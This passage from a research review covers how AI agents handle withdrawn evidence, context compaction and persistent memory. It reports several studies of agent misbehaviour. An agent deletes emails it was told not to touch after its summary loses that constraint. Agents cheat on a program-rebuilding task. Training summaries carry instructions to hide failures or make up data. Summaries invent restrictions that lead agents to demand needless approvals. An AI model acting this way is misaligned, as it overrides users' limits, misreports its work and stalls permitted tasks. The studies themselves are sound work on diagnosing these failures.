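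In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) provide the nearest evidence. They tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. The conversations begin with general rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds usually fly", and then reveal one new fact at a time, such as that a particular bird is a penguin. They replaced the names of real animals with invented words so that models couldn't answer from memory. After each fact, they asked the model whether a conclusion still held. In the problems about general rules, they also asked whether the new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference.

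GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning, was right about the conclusion 64.3% of the time on the easier problems of this type and 55.1% on the harder ones. Nearly all the models did better with facts that supported their current answer than with facts that undermined it. Several correctly identified that a new fact weakened the conclusion but still kept the conclusion.

These models held on to conclusions for too long, whereas most of those that Park and colleagues tested gave them up too soon. The wording of the messages may explain the difference. A new fact in DERELAB comes with no instruction to take anything back, so the model has to connect it to the conclusion. A message that says "withdraw" strongly hints that something should change, and a model can follow the hint without checking whether anything should. If so, both groups of models respond to the wording of an update instead of working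 out what it implies, and neither is especially stubborn or pliable.

### Information a model should ignore

A model may also go on using the withdrawn text itself. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ICF-Bench, 2,000 dialogues in which a model has to disregard some of its context and keep the rest. Advanced models did well when there was nothing to disregard but struggled when there was something. Remembering the dialogue better didn't make a model better at ignoring the right parts of it. The effect of longer contexts varied by scenario.

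Replacing a value many times causes a similar problem. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tests models by giving them a long stream of updates to named quantities, then asking for the latest value of each. Although the answers come just before the question, accuracy fell towards zero as updates accumulated, because models returned outdated values. It dropped by about the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Telling models to ignore the earlier input helped only slightly.

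ForgetBench's *Benchmark // Instructed Forgetting* (2026), an anonymous leaderboard, tests more recent commercial models by telling them to forget something and then trying to get the information back out. On its leak measure, where 100 is best, GPT 5.5 scored 89.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 23.7. On a broader score that also rewards staying useful, GPT 5.5 came last of ten models with 64.0, and Fable 5 scored 78.2. The rankings deserve little weight because the conversational part has just 42 items and uses other AI models as judges. The leak measure also covers only what a model reveals, so an agent could score well by never mentioning the guest's allergy again while still leaving nuts out of every recipe.

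If an agent must stop using a piece of information, deleting the text is therefore safer than asking the agent to disregard it. But deletion also removes the explanation of what was wrong with it, and any answer the agent has already drawn from the text stays in the conversation unless someone deletes that too.

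## Clearing and summarising the context

In long tasks, an agent's software regularly removes evidence that nobody has withdrawn, to save space. Even a million-token context window can fill up, and models tend to reason less well over long inputs before that happens. Keeping the full history in storage solves only part of the problem, because the model still has to read whatever it uses. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate that if Claude Fable 5 summarised an 800,000-token history afresh for every request, each 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write. Agents therefore summarise once, continue from the summary, and later summarise it again along with whatever has happened since.

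### How deployed agents shorten their context

The mildest method replaces old tool results, such as the contents of files, with placeholders. When a developer switches this on for Claude, Anthropic's software by default starts clearing once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The tool calls usually stay in the context, so the model can identify a file it opened and open it again. An agent with persistent memory gets a warning before results are cleared and can save what it needs. Developers can also clear the model's earlier reasoning while leaving its answers in the context.

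Compaction replaces all earlier messages with a summary. In Claude's version on Amazon's cloud service, it starts by default at 150,000 tokens, and a developer's own instructions for the summary completely replace the standard ones, according to AWS's *Compaction*. Another version runs in the developer's code. Its standard instructions, which Anthropic publishes, are to record the user's constraints and preferences, the reasons for each decision, and the approaches that failed. Anthropic advises against this version for tasks that depend on precise recall of early details.

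OpenAI compacts a conversation into an encrypted item and sometimes keeps a few of the original messages. People aren't meant to read this item, so a developer can't check which evidence it contains.

A placeholder shows an agent where something is missing, but a summary shows at most that there was an earlier conversation. Anthropic describes Claude as continuing from the summary as if it were the original history. Unless the summary lists what was left out, the agent can't tell whether a missing topic was omitted or never came up. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, but Tirmazi and colleagues report that this warning goes to the user.

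Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, propose a method that tracks the reasons for an agent's actions. As the agent works, the method divides its history into episodes of exploration, such as reading files, and episodes of action, such as editing them, and records which explorations each action relied on. When the context runs out of space, a fixed procedure removes the oldest actions first, since their effects are already on disk. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it, so the actions still in the context keep the explorations behind them. It never removes the user's messages.

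In a trial, one agent completed 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a fresh session for each task. The method depends on the agent labelling its work correctly. Frequent removals can also raise costs because the provider can't reuse its earlier processing of the text. Semenov and Dorofeev say that removing text without calling a model rules out invented content. But the agent also writes a short summary of each exploration to replace it later, and that summary could be wrong.

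### What a summary can keep

Whoever shortens a context must choose what to keep without knowing what questions will follow. Tirmazi and colleagues model this with two games. In both, an opponent chooses the contents of the context, the compactor shortens them to at most B bits, and then a question arrives.

In the Context Selection Game, the compactor can only keep or drop whole items. If item x takes up s(x) bits, the compactor chooses a set S for which

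sum of s(x) over the items in S ≤ B

and its score depends on how well S answers the question. Clearing old tool results is a strategy of this kind. In the Context Generation Game, the compactor can write any message of up to B bits, and a reader answers using only the message and the question. This covers summaries.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest budget for a given error rate in the second game equals the one-way communication complexity. This is the length of the shortest message that Alice, who has the context, can send to Bob, who has the question, to keep his answers within that error rate. The proof is short because the compactor and the reader do exactly what Alice and Bob do. The result is useful because known limits on such messages also apply to summaries.

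They also prove that writing a message can take less space than selecting items to keep. Suppose there are 1,024 possible error codes, each 10 bits long, and the agent must later list exactly which ones occurred. A message can record this with one bit per code, or 1,024 bits in all. A selector that never makes a mistake needs room for 10,240 bits, because it must keep a different selection for every possible set of codes. There are only as many selections as sets, so it must use every selection, including the one that keeps all 1,024 codes.

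For some questions even the best message saves very little. Suppose an agent finds that a program uses N outside packages, each identified by m bits, and a user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to record the whole set, which takes at least

N × (m − log₂ N) bits

For 1,000 packages with 64-bit names, that is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the full list.

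The urn agent is in a much better position, because after a million draws it could keep just the numbers of red and black balls. These two counts take about 40 bits and support the same credence in urn A as the full record. But like the agent that kept only its credence of 0.7, the urn agent couldn't correct for a misread draw, because it wouldn't know which count to reduce.

Real summaries can fall far short of these limits. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. The instructions said that every later question would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, and the model, using them, was wrong 50.5% to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard way of storing a set approximately, would have been wrong about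 a third of the time. With the full list in its context, the model was wrong only 2% of the time.

This result comes from one service on an unusual task, and the model might have done better with a longer summary. It did at least note in each summary that it couldn't store the list, and it described the kinds of address on the list instead.

### Constraints that disappear

The theory covers a single compaction. Later ones can only lose more, but Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors grow. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured the loss for 20 project decisions, each mentioned once in a conversation of 88 turns. All of the decisions departed from common practice, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of three, or using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. After one compaction 91% of the decisions survived, after two 62%, and after three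 46%. The model replaced the missing ones with the usual values without expressing any doubt, so only somebody who remembered the original decisions would have noticed.

Lost facts had a different effect. Zahn and Chana also had a model compress 2,000 facts about drugs to about a 37th of their length, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% of the questions correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%. A direct question about a drug reveals that the fact is missing, but nobody asks an agent how many retries to allow before it writes the code, so a missing limit can go unnoticed.

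The exact percentages depend heavily on the setup. When Zahn and Chana tested fact recall across several models, the same Claude model answered 25% of questions correctly after twofold compression and none after fivefold. The project conversation was also only 23,000 characters long, far too short to need compaction in practice.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show that an agent can break a constraint that its context summary has lost. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the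 summary kept it. Repeating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had also redescribed the job as deleting emails.

Their test suite, ConPACT, plants constraints like this one in contexts of about 100,000 tokens and checks whether they survive. On average, only 17% did. Rules about how to work, such as checking a source before answering, survived least often. Constraints survived more often in shorter contexts, and usually also when they came near the end. Emphatic wording helped a little. With one model and prompt, calling a constraint important raised its survival rate from 9% to 22%.

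Many of the planted contexts were artificial, however. The chat contexts each joined about 128 separate conversations, with the constraint usually in the first. A summariser could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied by the last. A second set, SWE-Natural, avoids this problem by using 126 constraints that people wrote in real software requests, along with the agent's work on each request. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

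As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose using a small model to read each user message as it arrives and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the software attaches to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the planted constraints. When given two possible actions, a model chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% with the summary alone.

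### Why task scores can hold up

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave agents three kinds of long task: reproducing machine-learning research, rebuilding a program from its behaviour and documentation, and training a small language model. They then varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about a million tokens, did about equally well throughout. At the lowest setting GPT-5.4 compacted its context at least 15 times per run on average. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, was less robust, and its score on reproducing research fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting. (The training results varied too much to show an effect either way.)

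No alternative consistently beat an ordinary summary written by the model itself, not even saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult. Removing the model's reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's research score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't affect Claude Opus 4.6.

The same agents' summaries also left out some of their instructions. The program-rebuilding task has three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints, the summaries were missing an average of 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The average differed greatly between models, with 2.73 rules missing for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The missing rules can't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began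 before the first compaction.

Both results can be true because the agent's work is saved on disk. An agent that forgets what it has written can recover most of the evidence about the state of the task by rereading its files. Its instructions exist only in the conversation, so once a summary omits one, later summaries can't restore it. Scores also mostly measure whether the finished program works, and an agent can write a working program while breaking a rule about how to build it.

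Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Unlike a half-built feature, an instruction not to touch a folder leaves no trace in the code.

The measured survival rates for constraints still vary widely:

| Study | Constraints | Share kept |
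|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana | 20 project decisions, one compaction | 91% |
| Zahn and Chana | the same, three compactions | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues | planted in long contexts | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | from real software requests | at most 28.6% |
| Salle and colleagues | three rules against cheating, first compaction | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | the same, tenth compaction | 36% |
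| Salle and colleagues | from real coding sessions | 81% |

The survival rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real coding sessions were requirements about what to build, which survive well, while Wang and colleagues counted only rules about how to do the job. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because instructions about how to work still survived 64% of the time in the coding sessions. Model strength may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open-weight models, and the differences between models on the cheating rules suggest that stronger ones write better summaries.

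Disk storage also can't help with every task. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that included an agent built on GPT-5 that used compaction. The agent scored 70.5 on a web research test, where a few documents usually contain the answer, but 0.1 on a test where the answer depended on almost every line of the input.

### Instructions nobody gave

A summary can also add restrictions or permissions that the agent was never given. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied this with office and coding tasks in which a hidden ledger recorded what the agent was allowed to do. Two small open-weight models worked on the tasks and wrote summaries for themselves partway through. On fresh test tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's included a restriction that didn't exist. Another 0.1% and 1.3% included a permission that the agent didn't have. These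 are probably underestimates, because the AI models that confirmed the errors checked only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

In one case of false permission, a colleague, Ben Mehta, approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary included his approval, with one condition, but left out the withdrawal. This restored the agent's belief that it could rename the folder, which it had rightly given up. If the summary had left out both messages, the agent would have had no reason to think it could go ahead.

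To test whether such sentences mattered, Chu restarted agents from the moment of compaction with either the original summary or a copy with the false sentence replaced by neutral filler. Removing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu pooled those runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Agents in the first group never acted without permission when they had the full history instead of a summary.

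Removing false restrictions made less difference. In the main test, which Chu had planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 with the edited ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these restrictions arose when an agent asked to publish to the wrong place and misunderstood the refusal, which the summary then recorded as a general need for approval. With that sentence deleted, the next agent still didn't know where it could publish. When the summary stated the correct permission instead, agents asked for confirmation in only 43 runs.

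Other restrictions began as guesses in the agent's reasoning before the summary. The system prompt had said "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced this with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

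Larger models have made similar mistakes during training. Chu cites OpenAI's reports of summaries in which the model had written instructions to itself. In one case, the next instance followed restrictions that the previous one had invented. Some summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged these in 2.15% of one model's training summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading reduced the rate in later training.

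### Falling back on a default

If an agent loses the instruction to retry seven times, ur-prior conditionalisation recommends that it go back to what it would have expected without that instruction. Three retries is a common choice, so the agent might think three most likely, but its prior would also give some credence to other numbers. Using three as a default leaves those other numbers out. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in three retries would still have 0.4 left for them, which might be enough to make it check.

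The agent also has evidence that its prior lacks, because it knows that it is reading a summary. How much it should infer from the summary's silence depends on how often summaries lose constraints. If r is its prior credence that the user set a special rule and k is the chance that such a rule would survive compaction, its credence after finding no rule should be

cr(rule | silence) = r × (1 − k) / (r × (1 − k) + 1 − r)

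If r is 0.2, Zahn and Chana's survival rate of 91% after one compaction lowers the credence to about 0.02, and the agent can reasonably go ahead with the default. Their rate of 46% after three compactions lowers it only to about 0.12. An agent that treats silence as proof that there was no rule assumes that k is 1, which none of these studies supports.

Whether a credence of 0.12 should change what the agent does depends on the stakes. The wrong number of retries is usually easy to fix, so the agent might as well use three and mention the assumption. If the agent is about to delete somebody's emails, a 12% chance that she had told it to wait is a good reason to ask first.

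## Stored conclusions whose evidence has gone

A note in persistent memory can guide an agent for months, whereas a context summary usually matters only until the task ends. Many of these notes are conclusions the agent drew from other stored items. If someone deletes or corrects one of those items, the conclusion stays unchanged unless the software links the two. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user profile, where a claim may remain active after someone removes the conversation it was based on.

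### How a note outlives its source

Suppose the urn agent, after drawing red, red and black, uses its note "probably urn A, credence 0.7" to work out the chance that the next ball is red, and saves the answer as a second note:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Someone then finds that the second ball was black and corrects the entry. The corrected draws support a credence of 0.3 in urn A and a 0.42 chance of red, but both notes still contain the old figures. Searching the store for "second draw" won't find the notes, because neither mentions it. New evidence doesn't remove the error. If the agent draws another red ball and updates from its note, its credence in A rises to 0.845, while the corrected draws and the new one together support 0.5.

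Other notes lacked enough support when they were written. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories that software had written from long conversations and found that 17% to 21% didn't follow from anything said earlier. A memory can fail this test even if each part is true. For instance, if a user mentions a new job and a move to Boston, a model may write that she moved because of the job. Liu and Zhao also had three language models screen memories before storage, and the models approved between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones.

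### Answers that rest on an old conclusion

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outdated conclusion matters. They simulated a supply-chain assistant that receives 24 facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong. As the facts arrive, the assistant answers yes-or-no questions about them and stores its answers. A program corrects each wrong fact twenty steps after it arrives.

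Accuracy on questions asked after a correction was 0.996 when the researchers also removed the outdated conclusion and 0.907 when they left it in memory. It was 0.991 when they replaced the conclusion with an unrelated sentence of the same length, so the outdated conclusion's content caused the drop, not the extra text.

The effect was larger in a public test where the answer to one question is needed to look up the next. When an update had made a stored intermediate answer wrong, keeping that answer lowered one model's accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553 and another's from 0.974 to 0.763. When the stored answer was still right, keeping it made almost no difference. These figures come from only 38 questions where the stored answer had become wrong and 24 where it hadn't.

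A stored conclusion is also hard to correct if the working behind it is gone. In an example from *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The tester gets the model to accept that the pens cost $27 altogether, so it settles on a total of $55 instead of $46. Software then shortens the conversation to a brief note. In the next session, the tester points out where the mistake was without giving the right answer. The model can work out the total again if the note kept the prices and quantities, but even the most capable model can't if the note kept only "the total is $55".

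Four of the eight models that Kwon tested repeated the wrong total when their memory held a note of it without the working, although they declined to answer when their memory was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases. But when the OpenAI and Anthropic models had to fill in a required field with no option to decline, they entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. Kwon concludes that such a memory is worse than an empty one. However, every note in the test contained an error, so we can't tell from the result how often a note without its working is still useful.

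Kwon's remedy is to keep the inputs and drop the total, since the model can recalculate it. With one added instruction to do this when writing notes, models recovered the right answer 49% to 88% of the time, or every time if a stronger model wrote the notes. The remedy works only when the inputs are short enough to fit.

### Which conclusions need repair

An agent that recalculated every conclusion derived from a corrected fact would waste much of that work, because a conclusion can still hold after the fact changes. Suppose the assistant believed that two ports were open and stored "yes" when asked whether either was. If one turns out to be closed, the answer is still yes. For one of the models that Chae and colleagues tested, 682 of the 2,630 conclusions derived from corrected facts were wrong after the correction.

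An agent's record of dependencies can therefore safely omit some of them, as long as it includes what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of inputs that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. If the question is whether at least two of four facts are true, any two true ones form a certificate, and the answer stands as long as neither changes. If one changes, the agent works out the answer again from all four facts and records a new certificate. Chae and colleagues prove that this keeps every stored conclusion consistent with the current facts, provided that the agent calculates each answer correctly and the pattern of dependencies stays fixed.

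An agent that records only the facts that would each have changed its answer can fail to update that answer when several facts change. Suppose the answer is yes if at least two of four facts are true, and the agent believes three are. Changing any one fact leaves the answer at yes, so the agent records no dependencies. If two of the three later turn out to be false, the answer should become no, but the agent has no link from those facts to the stored answer.

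Chae and colleagues also had a language model choose which facts supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, its records covered only half of a corrected fact's descendants but at least 95% of those that were wrong. Random records of the same size covered about two thirds of the wrong descendants. Selective records of this kind cut the number of recalculations by 44% to 57%, but having a model write them used many tokens. In one setup, it took about 100,000 tokens per run and saved fewer than 3,000.

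The savings also depend on how precise the stored conclusions are. If someone deletes the black ball from the urn agent's record, the note "probably urn A" is still right but the stored credence of 0.7 is wrong, because the credence rises to 0.845. Almost any change to the draws alters a stored credence, so an agent that stores degrees of belief can leave out few dependencies. Likewise, in the chained lookups, 94% to 100% of the intermediate answers derived from an updated fact had to change.

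### Doubts that disappear in storage

Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to rewrite conversations as short, self-contained facts, a step called consolidation. The rewriting can remove words that show how sure the speaker was. Suppose the urn agent only glimpsed the second ball and thinks it was red, and its glimpses are right 80% of the time. The other two draws cancel, so its credence in urn A should be

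(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) / ((0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)) = 0.62

If the stored note reads "the second ball was red", an agent that relies on it will arrive at 0.7, although it has no new evidence.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how stored conclusions affect an agent's decisions, using two memory products. In several test conversations, someone mentions early on that a colleague, Alice, is an administrator, but her role later changes to viewer. An agent then reads the stored memory and decides whether to approve requests made in her name. When the conversation included the change, both products stored the new role and the agent approved nothing it shouldn't have. When the change happened outside any conversation the products had processed, both still listed her as an administrator, with no sign that this might be out of date. The agent then wrongly approved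 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. It couldn't have known about the change, but it would have had a reason to check if the stored note had shown that it came from a passing remark.

Kwon gave five models the same false claim about Alice in different wordings to find out what the agents were responding to. When the claim was stated flatly, each model wrongly approved 81% of the requests. Attributing it to a user made a large difference for only one model, whose rate fell to 47%. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%, and describing the claim as recorded but never verified lowered it to 1% or less. "Reportedly" had almost no effect. The models' decisions mostly depended on how confident a note sounded and hardly at all on where it came from. A Bayesian would use both, because a source's reliability determines how much its statement should change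 a belief.

Warnings added afterwards didn't solve the problem. An "unverified" label beside a flat statement helped some models much more than others. Telling the agents not to trust their memory made them refer every request elsewhere, even when the memory was correct. Kwon had more success instructing the consolidating model to preserve the speaker's doubts, which reduced wrong approvals from 45% to 10% and didn't affect decisions based on firm statements. Giving the agent a directory of current roles eliminated the errors in the three models tested, but that directory was always right. All the conversations were invented for the test, so they show that consolidation can cause such errors but not how often it does.

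### Noticing that an old memory no longer holds

People often mention a change without saying which earlier statement it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make the connection. The benchmark has 400 scenarios, with the old and new remarks hidden in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, the new remark affects the old one indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work every day says months later that she has broken her leg.

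Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. The first was directly about whether the old fact still held, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumed the old fact was still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle she rides every day. The third was a request for a commuting plan for the week, with no mention of either remark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

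| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same subject | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | GPT-5.4, same subject | GPT-5.4, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 92 | 69 | 35 | 9 |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Needs the new fact | 71 | 55 | 29 | 17 |

Gemini scored 55.2% overall, the highest of any existing model or memory system. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The gap between rows is more informative than the totals because it shows that a model can recognise an outdated fact when asked about it and still accept it when a user assumes it is true.

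Retrieving the right memory wasn't enough either. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the questions in the first two rows, yet it gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions that took the old fact for granted. When it stored a new remark, the old one was among the three closest entries in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, a prototype that identifies which older memories a new remark affects as soon as the remark arrives. This raised the overall score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest share of the gain came from rejecting false assumptions. With CUPMem, the model still answered fewer than half of the questions like the commuting-plan one correctly.

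Some scenarios call for less certainty than the benchmark assumes. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in her boot after the heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats this as evidence that she no longer lives in Portland. But she might be on holiday in Arizona, so an agent should become less confident that she lives in Portland without ruling it out. In the broken leg scenario, the old memory about cycling will probably be true again once the leg heals, so deleting it would be a mistake.

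*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) archives contradicted memories instead of deleting them. Each memory has a key, such as a particular user preference, and the software stops retrieving the stored value when enough evidence contradicts it. In simulations where the right choice of tool suddenly reversed, an agent that archived contradicted memories succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory and 21% for one that kept every memory active. But contradicting the value under one key does not change conclusions stored under other keys.

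### Following the dependencies

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, extend the repair to those conclusions by storing memories in a graph with links between them, much as Doyle's truth maintenance system did. Suppose an agent has stored that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, has concluded that it suits the user's trip, and has planned the trip around it. It then reads that the hotel is full. PACMI processes the change as follows:

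1. A language model compares the new information with the stored memories and finds that it replaces the one about the rooms, which the software marks as superseded.
2. The software follows the links from that memory. It marks the conclusion about the hotel as needing verification and keeps the plan only as a historical record.
3. When the user asks about the trip, retrieval favours current memories. If she asks about the past, it favours the old ones.
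4. A further check looks for outdated assumptions in her question and gives the answering model the current facts.

On 300 test questions, PACMI was right 99% of the time and the best alternative 90%. Most of this advantage came from step 4, since accuracy fell to 83% without it. Leaving out step 2, which passes the change along the links, increased the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each test case had only six old memories, and the answering model nearly always saw the new information anyway, so the links could add little. The researchers also supplied the links, whereas a working agent would have to identify them. Overwriting old memories clearly made questions about the past harder to answer, as a method that rewrote them in place got only 42% of those questions right.

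Links between a stored conclusion and its evidence matter more when several steps separate the conclusion from the news that affects it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that publishes software and must first verify that each item passes a check. To save effort, it remembers which items have passed. A library may pass because it uses a model that passed, and the model passed because it was signed with a valid key. Weeks later, a security notice announces that the key is no longer valid but doesn't mention the library. When a user asks the agent to publish the library, the agent retrieves a record that the library passed, which was true when the agent stored it.

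When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 items (62%) that had become unsafe because of a failure elsewhere. The rate was 55% when the failure was one link away and 71% when it was three or more. Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, stores each verdict with the exact versions of everything it rests on. Before the agent sees a verdict, the software follows these links through the whole store. If any supporting item has failed or has a newer version, the software marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent checks the item again. This reduced unsafe publications to four, with 37% fewer verification calls than checking everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe for these items but took 32% more checks than Tether.

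Marking a verdict as unsettled rather than failed is a contraction. Some of the withdrawn verdicts were still correct, because a newer version of a component doesn't make the old one unsafe. Withdrawing them meant the agent had to run extra checks.

Tether depends on recording the links when the agent reaches a verdict. The figure of four unsafe items comes from conversations that stated the dependencies and asked for verification in the same message. When the dependencies came up in a separate conversation before the verification, the agent published 9.4% of the unsafe items, and when they came up afterwards, it published 22.1%. Nearly all of these errors involved a missing link. When a smaller open-weight model kept the records, the rate was 30% even with the dependencies and the verification request in the same message.

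Asking a model to cite its sources is another way to get links, but the citations are often incomplete. When Liu and Zhao found that a memory's citations didn't support it, a wider search of the conversation turned up the missing support in nearly 60% of cases. An agent relying on those citations wouldn't notice if one of the uncited passages changed.

### Working out the conclusion again

Finding an outdated conclusion helps only if the agent can replace it with a correct one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured the two steps separately, using a year of synthetic e-mails, calendar entries and other records for each of 20 invented people. A memory might contain a list of someone's important contacts, defined as those she has met at least a certain number of times in recent weeks. If m is the share of changed items that the agent fails to notice, r the share it gets right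 after recalculating, and a the share that are right without recalculation, its accuracy on changed items is

accuracy = (1 − m) × r + m × a

When people changed their definitions, a memory that detected none of the changes was correct on 7.5% of the affected items. A memory that detected nearly every change and used a 9-billion-parameter model to recalculate the affected items was correct on 6.7%. The second memory had almost eliminated m, but r was no better than a.

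Four open-weight models correctly recalculated at most a quarter of the changed definition-based items, while ordinary programs got at least 91% right. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 92% when it could read every relevant record, but this took up to 44,000 tokens per item. The weaker models closed most of the gap when a model wrote a program to do the calculation. For simple facts, such as a contact's employer, most of the models did nearly as well as exact recomputation.

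Links to cited records also missed some of the changed items here, 17% after some records had changed and 32% after a definition had changed, mostly because new records had become relevant after the agent stored its conclusion. The urn agent's note would have the same problem, because even if it listed all three draws as its sources, it wouldn't list a later fourth draw that also bears on the urn.

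### Repairing memory or re-reading the record

An agent that still has the original records could reread them each time instead of storing conclusions. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared this approach with repairing memory, using intensive-care records and two open-weight 7-billion-parameter models. The models had to list a patient's medications after a document was withdrawn as misfiled or a dose changed.

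Repairing only the affected notes used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens at the revision step than rebuilding the whole memory. But extracting the notes and reading them later also takes tokens, and for short records the notes were longer than the originals. In the main test, local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens over the whole process as re-reading the records. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory needed fewer tokens than re-reading after 2 to 14 uses, but some of that saving was spurious because many extractions hit a length limit and left information out. Re-reading only the types of document that the task allowed used the fewest tokens at every length.

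Chu's comparison of accuracy was inconclusive. In an early test on 13 patients, both models reported the new dose for every patient when they re-read the records, but for only 8 or 9 when they used a rebuilt or repaired memory. In every miss, the model's notes contained the new dose but its answer omitted it, so the repair itself had worked. However, the models omitted other medications more often when they re-read the records. When Chu repeated the comparison in a pre-planned test, none of the four main results was statistically significant. Each involved only 8 or 11 patients, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

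No method listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts. But every method had already removed the withdrawn document and the notes drawn from it, so the result doesn't show which method handles a withdrawal better.

### When the source can't be read again

An agent needs the source to re-read it or recalculate from it, and the source may no longer exist. Most of these experiments correct or discredit the evidence, so conclusions based on it should clearly be reconsidered. MemShift also deletes records, and then marks an answer correct only if it declines to give the deleted fact. This fits ur-prior conditionalisation, under which lost evidence stops counting. On the view that a belief can stay reasonable after its grounds are forgotten, the old answer would be acceptable too, as long as nothing had discredited the record.

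How well an agent can correct a conclusion after losing the evidence for it depends on what else it stored. If the urn agent has deleted its draws and kept only the 0.7, it can't remove the effect of the second draw if that draw turns out to be unreliable. If it had also recorded the factor by which each draw changed the odds (7/3, 7/3 and 3/7), it could divide out the second factor and arrive at 0.5. But those factors also reveal the colour of every ball drawn, so recording them would be unsuitable if someone wanted the draws erased.

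## Deleting information from a whole agent on request

A person who asks an agent to forget her home address is asking it to discard good evidence for something that is still true, rather than correcting a mistake. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. The right has exceptions, for instance when the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Xu and colleagues point out that such legal language doesn't define a technical test for whether the data are gone.

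### Copies that survive

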